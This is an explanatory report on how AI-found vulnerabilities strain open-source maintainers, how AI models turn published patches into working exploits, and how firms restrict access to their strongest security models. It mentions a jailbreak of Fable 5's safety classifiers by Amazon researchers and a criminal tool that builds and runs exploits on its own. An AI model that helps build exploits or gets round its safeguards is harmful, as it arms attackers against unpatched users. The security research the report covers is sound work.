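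Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, but only 11% described one that curl counts as a vulnerability. The first figure is close to the outside firms' 94%. Together, these results suggest that the models seldom invent bugs but often overstate what an attacker could do with them. Stenberg largely agrees, calling the reports high in quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". He adds that curl recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. The program is also heavily audited, so scanners may find more serious flaws elsewhere.

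A flaw counts as "patched" if its maintainer has released a fix since Anthropic reported it. The fix may be incomplete, and users may not have installed it. Anthropic's report may not have prompted the fix, because the count includes flaws whose maintainers never replied, and other researchers increasingly find the same bugs. However, some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to use Claude to look for the patch.

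### Why repair is slow

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how seven experienced curl maintainers handled three or four security reports a week. Someone usually replied within an hour, but assessing a report took several people hours or days, and most reports turned out not to concern security.

By October 2026, curl was receiving about ten reports a day for days on end, according to *Daniel's week* of October 24 (Stenberg, 2026). That is roughly twenty times the earlier rate, with much the same people handling the reports. The team is also fixing more. Curl's October release came with 24 published vulnerabilities, and *Daniel's week* of October 16 (Stenberg, 2026) counts another 55 patches to carry the fixes back into three older versions still in use. The team did this in six weeks instead of the usual eight.

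In 2025 maintainers complained mainly of "slop", machine-written reports of bugs that did not exist. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) argues that maintainers now get high-quality reports instead, and cites a benchmark on which models went from finding under 20% of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Better reports do not necessarily mean less work. Maintainers can close a false report once the bug fails to reproduce, but even a trivial real bug needs a decision and usually a fix. Machine-written reports are also very long, even when the bug is simple.

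Many of the new reports concern combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. The curl team considered dismissing all low-severity reports. But Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that someone who believes a flaw deserves a CVE number can appeal, and another body may then issue one anyway. Since October 26, the team has instead asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, hoping that more volunteers will help. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to use those flaws, but he sees no way to avoid it.

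Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed time to design patches. High- and critical-severity bugs took an average of two weeks to patch, a figure that presumably excludes bugs still waiting for a fix. By November Anthropic had sent each project an average of seven or eight reports. A volunteer working through them one at a time, at two weeks each, would need about 15 weeks. Anthropic's new deadlines from January are 30 or 45 days.

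Anthropic is trying to reduce the load on maintainers. It agrees on a pace with them before sending many findings, includes a suggested patch where it can, and exempts findings that no human has reviewed from the new deadlines. It recommends its *OSS Scanner* only to projects that already keep up with their serious reports. However, the service shifts the work of checking findings from paid reviewers to maintainers. Curl joined willingly, but Stenberg writes that the project may reconsider if the findings stay this trivial.

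### Companies that fix their own code

Repair goes much faster where the people who receive the findings are paid to fix them. According to Anthropic, all 271 of Mozilla's repairs with Mythos Preview were to one version of its browser, Firefox 150. Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many bugs in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla has staff who know the code, can decide which bugs matter, and can release the patches themselves. Firefox is open source too, so publishing the code is not what slows repair in other projects.

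In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and proposes repairs, Anthropic's corporate customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 100 a day, compared with 3 a day for the open-source findings. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies fixing their own code, which means they don't have to wait for volunteers or coordinate disclosure. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

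These totals come from companies with something to sell, and an "issue" in an internal system may be far less serious than a flaw in a library that thousands of other programs use. Still, the companies shipped many patches. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), a survey of the names people have given to the flood, notes that Microsoft repaired a record 622 flaws in its July monthly release.

### An outside audit

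The harshest assessment of Glasswing comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity, attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in the year. It compares 217 fixes with the 37,966 findings and calls the result a "staggering failure".

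Some of this criticism rests on a misreading. The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, a list of fingerprints of its findings. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German AI site KIberblick, compared the audit with Anthropic's dashboard and found 629 patched findings there. VulnCheck's claim that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November involves the same confusion. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had himself noted 421 patched findings on the dashboard in September, so that count rose by 208. The complaint that the two records disagree is fair, though, because 412 of the patches have no matching "fixed" entry in the ledger.

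Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The jump in duplicates from 2 to 1,670 is therefore not evidence, as VulnCheck claims, that other people find the bugs while Anthropic's reports wait. The duplicates are still a problem for maintainers, because Anthropic had already reported many of these bugs to them more than once. VulnCheck has better evidence of delay in 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

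Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. Anthropic's contractors had agreed with Claude's ratings far more often than maintainers did. This may be largely because contractors judge a bug mostly from the code, while maintainers also know how people use the software. Whatever the reason, Claude's ratings are of limited help to maintainers deciding what to fix first.

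Attackers had used only 2 of the 442 vulnerabilities, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence, because even at the rate of about 1.4% that VulnCheck finds for vulnerabilities in general, one would expect only six, and the difference between two and six could easily be chance. The project also aims to repair flaws before attackers use them, so its success would also produce a low number.

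KIberblick, which runs a small AI search of its own, has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. It checked each finding before reporting it and attached evidence that others could reproduce. It sent an average of eight reports per project, about the same as Anthropic. This is one site's account of its own work, and the software may have attracted fewer other reports, but the results suggest that careful checking beforehand makes repair more likely.

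### A hundred thousand vulnerabilities

Anthropic's reports are a small part of a much larger increase in CVEs. On November 13, VulnCheck counted 100,222 for 2026. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) compares this with another tracker, CVE.ICU, which had 97,664 the next morning and 48,150 for all of 2025. Both 2026 counts were more than double that 2025 total with six weeks of the year left. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company sees to people searching with AI.

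The CVE total partly reflects how readily people apply for CVE numbers. Most of these flaws are old and people have only now found them, so software has not become twice as dangerous in a year.

It is less clear whether the new vulnerabilities are worse than the old ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is changing which types of vulnerability people find, as well as how fast they find them. The main difference, according to Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), is that flaws found with AI more often allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's machine over a network. But according to VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year, reported in CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*, attackers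 were just as likely to exploit AI-found flaws as others.

Both results can be true, because Google's is about what a flaw would let an attacker do and VulnCheck's is about what attackers have done so far. Researchers may also point their models at software where a flaw would do the most harm, which would raise the share of dangerous flaws they find regardless of how capable the models are.

Google's totals (Greig, 2026) suggest that attacks have grown more slowly than discoveries. Monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 distinct vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace the year would end with about 210, an increase of two-thirds. Attackers are still exploiting more vulnerabilities than last year, though a smaller share of those disclosed, and defenders have to sort through all the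 disclosures to find the flaws that matter.

In early November Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, thought the flood of AI-prompted patches might have peaked. Three weeks earlier, Stenberg had written that he expected no decrease for months.

### How a machine repairs a bug

If AI has made vulnerabilities easy to find, the obvious remedy is to have it fix them too. Automatic repair usually has four steps, which the earlier example of the 64-cell buffer can illustrate.

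The system first reproduces the failure by building the program with memory checks on and finding an input that triggers them, in this case a name that is too long. That input confirms the bug and can be used to test any repair.

The model then proposes a change. To do this, it has to trace the failure to its cause, because a program may crash far from the mistake that damaged its memory. In this example, it might add a check on the length of the name just before the program copies it.

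The system then tests the repair by rebuilding the program, rerunning the failing input, and running the project's existing tests to check whether the change broke anything else. If a test fails, the model revises the repair using the error message. A more thorough system also fuzzes the repaired program, in case a slightly different input still causes the overflow.

The last step is review, in which someone checks whether the change removes the cause or only the symptom, whether it fits the rest of the code, and whether others will be able to maintain it. A second AI model can do a first reading, but in an open-source project a maintainer decides what goes in. The first three steps need little human time, but review adds to the same queue as the bug reports.

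### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US agency DARPA had already shown in August 2025 that the first three steps could run without people. Its two-year AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build autonomous systems that would find and patch vulnerabilities. In the final, seven of these autonomous systems searched real open-source programs, written in C and Java, in which the organizers had planted flaws.

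Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and the average task cost about $152. Team Atlanta, a group led by the Georgia Institute of Technology, won $4 million with 393 points. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori followed with 219 and 211 points, winning $3 million and $1.5 million. The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities and supplied patches for 11 of them.

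The competition systems depended on models far weaker than those of 2026, so these results are now mostly of historical interest. Even so, the systems repaired 80% of the planted flaws they found, while in Glasswing, with much better models, 12% of reported flaws have a known patch. The competition's organizers used automatic checks to decide immediately whether a patch counted, but a patch for working software has to wait for a maintainer, who will be responsible for the code for years afterward.

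### Repairs on working software

Google DeepMind applied the method to real projects with CodeMender, an agent introduced in October 2025. CodeMender combines a Gemini model with fuzzing, static analysis and tests that compare the program's behavior before and after a change, and a second model critiques each patch. In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, all reviewed by human researchers before submission.

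CodeMender can also rewrite code to guard against flaws that nobody has found yet. It added annotations to the image library libwebp that make the compiler insert bounds checks for each buffer. An overflow in the annotated code would stop the program instead of corrupting its memory. One such change can deal with many bugs, so it may save maintainers more time than separate patches would. In 2026 Google named CodeMender as its tool for automatically fixing vulnerabilities, alongside Big Sleep, an agent that finds them.

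The 2026 evidence on how well AI patches work is mixed. The 2,100 repairs made through Claude Security show that companies accept many such patches, but not how much their engineers had to change them. For curl, several of the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner included a suggested patch, and a few of these patches were almost exactly right. More often, a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix. The team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems thirteen days after the email arrived.

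The curl project had a better experience with AISLE. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits the company with finding 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or person has found in curl. Its employees have also written several dozen changes to curl's code. AISLE uses AI tools too, but Stenberg stresses the skilled people behind them. Much of the benefit probably came from AISLE's employees doing some of the repairs, which left less work for curl's volunteers.

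### Patches that pass their tests and are still wrong

Suppose a patch for the 64-cell buffer cuts every name off after 64 characters. This fixes the memory-safety bug, since the 80-character name no longer causes an overflow, and the project's old tests still pass because they all use short names. But the login now treats two users whose names begin with the same 64 characters as the same user, so one of them may be able to open the other's files.

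A patch can also be too narrow. A second function may copy names into the same buffer without a check, and no test will reveal this if the failing input never reaches that function. A patch that rejects every name longer than ten characters is too broad. It prevents the overflow but makes the program useless to many users, and it still passes if no test contains a longer name.

The tests miss these mistakes because they consist of one bad input and the checks the developers wrote before they knew about the bug. They are a weak specification, like the one an empty list satisfies in the sorting example. Fuzzing the patched program would probably catch the second copying function, but it would not catch the confused users, because that mistake doesn't cause a crash.

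One of the 45 curl reports proposed a plausible patch that would have replaced correct code with code containing the vulnerability the report described. A maintainer who knew the code noticed the error, but one receiving ten new reports a day might miss it. A project that accepted patches automatically would have had to rely on its tests alone.

Incomplete fixes are more common and are soon found. Stenberg describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who, whenever curl publishes its fixes, look for similar mistakes nearby and for anything the patch missed. Their reports create more work for the maintainers, and attackers can read the same patches.

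## Patches turned into exploits: the race to update

Software makers cannot hide a patch from attackers, because they have to send it to everyone who uses the software. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take scarce experts weeks of work, but AI models can now do much of it in hours.

### What a patch gives away

The patch for the 64-cell buffer adds a length check. Anyone who sees the patch learns that the old version lacked this check and where it was needed, so they don't have to search the rest of the program, which may run to millions of lines. The maker often also publishes an advisory giving the type of flaw and its severity. Owners need it to decide how urgently to update, but attackers can read it too.

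Fixes to open-source software often become public before users can install them, because the developers work in the open. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), examined 18 Firefox fixes. The median time between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and its release to users was 19 days.

Even with a patch to guide them, attackers used to need time to build an exploit. WannaCry, the malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, appeared 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear. The security company Mandiant looked at 25 N-days in 2020 and found that 16 took a month or more to exploit.

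### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues measured how far AI shortens this delay. They chose Firefox because it is close to the best case for defenders. It downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart to install them. They tested 18 fixes, all to Firefox's JavaScript engine. Six Claude models, working without internet access, had three attempts at each fix. A model first had to crash the old version in a way that did not crash the patched one, which showed it had found the right flaw. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that ran its own code, and prove this by reading a secret that the engine should not have been able to access.

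The second test used 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program, which is much harder to read. To succeed fully, a model had to start as a user with few privileges and take complete control of the machine. All 21 flaws became public after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers.

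| Result | Patches | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crash | 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox: working exploit | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Windows: crash | 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Windows: complete control | 21 | 8 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes and its first working exploit in just under an hour. All eight exploits took roughly 12 hours. If someone had started when Mozilla published that first fix, the exploit would have been ready about 18 days before users could install the patched version. On Windows, the 18 crashes took up to six hours and cost about $2,200 in total. The eight full exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

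Mythos Preview was also more consistent. The researchers gave three models 50 attempts at each Firefox fix. Mythos Preview produced a crash on every attempt for seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

The Windows results also cast some doubt on the ratings that organizations use to decide what to patch first. Microsoft bases these ratings on what human experts can do, and it had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 13 of them and took complete control through one rated unlikely. A crash is not an exploit, so this does not prove most of the ratings wrong.

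Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person can now turn a month's patches into exploits in a single afternoon, but the best model exploited fewer than half of the flaws in each of their two tests. Their reported times are the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, and they appear to assume that someone works on all the flaws at once. Neither test covered a whole attack. In the Firefox test, the models attacked the engine outside the full browser, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. Attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

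The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same results. But the models in the study are now at least half a year old, and stronger ones have since appeared, some of them open-weight. A well-equipped attacker could therefore probably do more by December than the June figures show.

### What attackers have done with patches

The first public report of attackers automating this work from start to finish came in November. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a program called exploit_agent that Google's threat analysts found on an exposed server. The program monitors patches to popular web applications, uses several AI models to write exploits for the flaws they fix, and runs those exploits without human approval. In September, the same analysts had not seen a fully autonomous attack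 system used against real targets.

The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. The stolen data is good evidence that a criminal was using the server, but weaker evidence that the AI exploits worked. The operator could have stolen it using ordinary scripts, also found on the server, for guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked sites. Google has not published a success rate to compare with Anthropic's.

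A case from late August involved far more victims. Attackers were exploiting two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software before the flaws became public. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, another group began a campaign that hit hundreds of organizations, and it took control of one organization's entire network within minutes. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, tracked the campaign. Investigators believe the group built its exploits with language models, but they inferred this from the attack and did not observe it directly.

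Attackers use AI on zero-days too. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes a zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI and planned to use on a large scale. Google may have prevented that use. Its analysts still think attackers may find N-days more efficient, since a patch leaves them much less code to search.

Attackers commonly exploited known flaws before these models existed. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, attackers got into customers' systems through flaws in third-party software in 44.5% of the cases Google observed in the second half of 2025, up from 2.9% in the first half. Most of those flaws were already public. The data cover only some of Google's customers and are not enough to attribute the increase to AI.

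### If half the remaining machines update each week

Suppose 100,000 machines run a program with a serious flaw, and the program's maker releases a patch today. Each week, half of the machines that still need the patch install it. After t days, the share of machines still exposed is ½ raised to the power t/7.

| Days until an exploit is ready | Share still exposed | Machines still exposed |
|---|---|---|
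| 1 | 91% | 90,600 |
| 7 | 50% | 50,000 |
| 14 | 25% | 25,000 |
| 30 | 5% | 5,100 |
| 59 | 0.3% | 290 |

An attacker who needs 30 days to turn a patch into an exploit finds about 5,100 machines to attack, while one who needs a day finds about 90,600, or about 18 times as many. The difference comes only from the attacker's speed, since the flaws and the rate at which defenders update are the same in both cases.

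Defenders would have to update much faster to cancel this out. To leave only 5% of machines exposed after one day, half of the remaining machines would have to update every 5.6 hours, which is 30 times as fast. Doubling the speed would only lower the share exposed after one day from 91% to 82%. It would still be worth doing, because attackers can't reach every machine at once, and the average machine would wait five days for its update instead of ten.

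Users are at greater risk if the fix is public before the release, as with Firefox. If the fix is public 19 days before the release, an attacker who builds an exploit in one day could use it for 18 days before anyone could install the patch. Even the slow attacker would have an exploit 11 days after the release, when 34% of machines were still exposed.

Real machines do not all update at the same rate, since some owners update within hours and others never do. By this formula, only 0.3% of machines would have been unpatched when WannaCry appeared, and it would hardly have spread. Microsoft's automatic update service for organizations typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled machines, and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues think it is among the faster ways of patching in use today. Faster exploits therefore matter most to owners who update within days or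 weeks, who used to be fairly safe. Owners who never update were already exposed to slower exploits.

### Does AI favor attackers?

The argument that AI favors attackers assumes that both sides find bugs equally well. Defenders must then also patch every bug on every machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched bug. AI speeds up nearly everything the attacker does, but much of the defenders' work still depends on maintainers, testing and restarts. The patch-gap example supports this point, since faster exploits expose more machines unless updates speed up too.

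Defenders have advantages that the example leaves out. They can search their software for bugs before releasing it, they have the source code, and they know what the program is supposed to do. They can also fix a bug for all users with a single patch, while an attacker has to break into each machine separately.

Access to source code may matter less than it used to. In his April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Bruce Schneier listed five unknowns in the contest between attackers and defenders, the first being how well AI could find flaws in closed-source programs. The Windows results two months later partly answered this by showing that a model can do without the source code when a patch shows it where to look, though finding a new flaw without a patch is harder.

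Attackers need only one bug, but it has to be one that the defenders have not already fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that when both sides invest more, attackers may gain at first and defenders later. A small calculation shows how this could happen with vulnerabilities. Suppose a program has ten serious bugs, and each side independently has a chance p of finding each one. If every fix reaches the attacker's target in time, the attacker can use only the bugs that it found and the defenders missed, an average of 10 × p × (1 − p). If only a share r of the fixes arrive in time, the average is 10 × p × (1 − rp).

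| Chance of finding each bug | Usable bugs if every fix arrives in time | Usable bugs if half of the fixes do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 5.0 |

If every fix arrives in time, better tools help attackers until each side finds half the bugs, and after that they help defenders. If half of the fixes or fewer arrive in time, better tools never reduce the number of bugs an attacker can use. About 12% of Anthropic's open-source reports have a known patch. At that rate, an attacker who finds nine of every ten bugs could use eight of them.

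The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that the two sides search independently. Similar models tend to find the same bugs, so attackers would have fewer that defenders had not also found. The calculation also leaves out the help that a patch gives to an attacker who had not found the bug, which makes late updates even riskier.

Lohn and Jackson (2022) studied the same problem with more detailed models in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*. They found that automating exploits helps attackers more than automating patch writing helps defenders, but that installing patches faster could matter more than either. Since then, AI has made both exploits and patches much quicker to write, while installation has sped up far less.

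Schneier is more optimistic about new software. AI could check it during development and remove every flaw that is easy to find. Programs that an AI writes for one person or company would also be harder to attack, because outsiders would seldom have a copy to study. In the best case, AI agents would keep scanning programs in use, repair them automatically and share each discovery with everyone who runs the same code. This would require new license terms, because vendors now control when their customers receive patches.

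Schneier is much less hopeful about old software. Many internet-connected cameras, cars and industrial controllers have no security team, and some cannot be updated at all. He also doubts that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because a repair needs testing within the whole system. Attackers could also manipulate the AI systems that defenders rely on, and he is unsure whether anyone will ever solve that problem.

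AI therefore seems likely to favor defenders of software that developers can search for flaws before release and update within hours, such as browsers and online services. It favors attackers when updates take weeks, as they do today for most factory and hospital equipment. A company with well-protected browsers may still be badly exposed through its machinery, and if attackers can choose where to break in, its security depends mostly on the systems that are slowest to update.

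### What faster patching costs

Organizations delay patches partly because a patch can break the systems it is meant to protect. In the example, suppose every owner tests the patch for a week before starting to install it. If an attacker needs 30 days to build an exploit, the delay raises the share of machines exposed when the exploit is ready from 5% to 10%, which may be acceptable if testing prevents a failure. If the attacker needs only one day, the delay leaves all 100,000 machines open to attack for six days.

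Installing patches also takes staff. Hendrix and Faler note that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos found. They also point to a series of outages in November 2026 as a sign that the rush to patch was breaking things, but only one of the large outages had a stated cause that supports this.

| Outage | Date in November | Stated cause | Was it a security patch? |
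|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 11–12 | defect in a July server update | Microsoft did not say |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 | new router and a faulty fiber line | no |
| United Airlines | 16 | none reported | unknown |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 | software bug | no sign of one |
| Apple | 17 | internal update | Apple did not say |
| Marriott | 17 | technical issue | unknown |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 | patches to PHP | yes |

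*NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports three days of trouble on the network that NSA staff use for classified messages. An October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, had led to urgent calls to update. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up after the patching. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites multiple sources who gave the same explanation.

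The link to AI is less certain. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI helped find the PHP flaws and that the repairs caused some limited outages. But *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) says it was not known whether AI or people had found the flaw behind the NSA's trouble.

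A badly installed router, not a security patch, caused the outage that grounded flights across the United States. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports the explanation FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress. Technicians had failed to install the router in Arkansas in October. On November 13 they forced the installation through despite a faulty fiber line, and the router flooded the network with messages. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 control centers.

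The update that caused Microsoft's outage was not rushed. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that it had passed its load tests and run worldwide for more than three months. The tests had focused on weaker machines, but the defect was worse on powerful ones. Microsoft (2026) reports that the defect appeared only when planned maintenance, extra traffic from the Teams messaging service and the busiest hours in North America coincided. An extra week of testing would probably have missed it. The update was also too old for Microsoft's usual ways of undoing a change, so engineers had to write a new change while the service was down.

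These cases suggest that delaying an update does not reliably prevent failures. Owners can instead install a patch on a few machines first, watch them for some hours, and keep a quick way to undo it. Software makers can help by making updates less disruptive. Mozilla now releases Firefox's smaller updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, and Microsoft delivers some urgent Windows patches without a restart.

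None of this helps much with a medical device or factory controller that its owner can stop only at fixed times. For such equipment, Schneier suggests AI systems that examine incoming traffic and block attacks before they reach the vulnerable program. Xiao and colleagues prefer to reduce the number of bugs that need patches, by rewriting critical parts in memory-safe languages and adding defenses that stop whole classes of exploit.

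## Restricted access: giving defenders the strongest tools first

Defenders would gain time if attackers had to wait for the strongest models, even if defenders could not update any faster. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public. A month later, OpenAI reserved its least restricted security model for vetted defenders. Both companies then had to decide who should get access and how to recognize attackers who applied.

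### The first partners

Eleven organizations joined Anthropic at the start of Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also received access.

Anthropic promised the defenders given access up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for about 5,000 searches like the one that found the old OpenBSD bug. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations, so about 96% of the support was for running the model. The credits can pay for finding bugs and drafting patches, but not for the time maintainers spend reviewing those patches, and review soon became the bottleneck.

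Anthropic said it restricted access because other developers would soon have equally capable models, some might not release them safely, and the harm to economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it wanted to release models of the same class eventually if new safeguards could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

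On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeated that the company did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

### A public version after nine weeks

A week later Anthropic decided that its safeguards were ready. On June 9 it released one model under two names. It made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone, with separate AI systems called classifiers that watch for requests about security, biology and chemistry. When they detect one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without the security classifiers, and Anthropic offered it only to organizations that already had Mythos Preview.

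| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic offered | To whom | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | about 50 organizations | partners only |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | about 150 more | partners had to meet security requirements |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | everyone | Opus 4.8 answers security requests |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | existing Mythos Preview users | partners only |
| August 21 | Mythos 5 inside Claude Security | corporate customers | users see findings and suggested patches, and cannot prompt the model |
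| October 6 | Mythos 5.1 and other models | approved security staff | permitted work depends on the access tier |

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly Anthropic went from saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a public version. The change was less sudden than the two June announcements suggest, because Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch.

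The evidence for the safeguards was good but not conclusive. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of forbidden tasks, and found none. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief first test. Anthropic wrote that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone could use them widely. To help catch them, it now keeps records of all use of these models for 30 days, including by business customers, because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

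Before this release in June, an attacker would have needed access to a model that few people could use. Since then, the public has been able to use the same underlying model, and only the safeguards prevent attackers from using its security capabilities.

### The government steps in

Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

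Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that applying this standard would prevent every developer from releasing new models. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

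Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, though it says that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

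The government eased the restrictions in stages. Constantin (2026) reports in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted defenders while Fable 5 was still restricted. The June 26 approval covered only a set of US organizations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding more often.

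The order kept Mythos 5 from its intended defenders for two weeks in the United States and longer for partners abroad. The damage was probably limited because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models.

Anthropic has since promised to let the government test important new models and their safeguards before release, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide computing power for the government's tests. These promises build on an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, which CyberScoop describes as scaled back. Anthropic wants the rules written into law and applied equally to all leading developers, partly so defenders know what access they can count on.

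### Checking who the defenders are

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began in the spring by relaxing the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for security professionals. In October the company extended it to Mythos and divided it into three tiers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). In the table below, a red team is a group that attacks its own organization's systems to test them.

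| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | authorized penetration tests, writing exploits | authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | organizations and individuals | organizations | organizations |
| Maximum users | no default limit | 75 | 25 |
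| Target for a decision | two days | two weeks | none |

Individual applicants must show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph. Organizations that want Red Team Access need proof of past security work, background checks on staff, and logins that resist phishing. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Some uses are banned in all three tiers, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

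OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a similar system. Ordinary GPT-5.5 has standard safeguards. Verified defenders get a version that refuses fewer of their requests, and a small group responsible for critical infrastructure gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive of the three. In OpenAI's example, ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to write an exploit that demonstrates a published flaw. The version for verified defenders writes it, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber will try it on a live server.

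OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. So OpenAI, like Anthropic since June, is mostly limiting who can get help with certain requests, rather than who can use a more capable model. Someone who bypassed the safeguards on GPT-5.5 would have nearly the same tool.

### A fuzzing laboratory in a day

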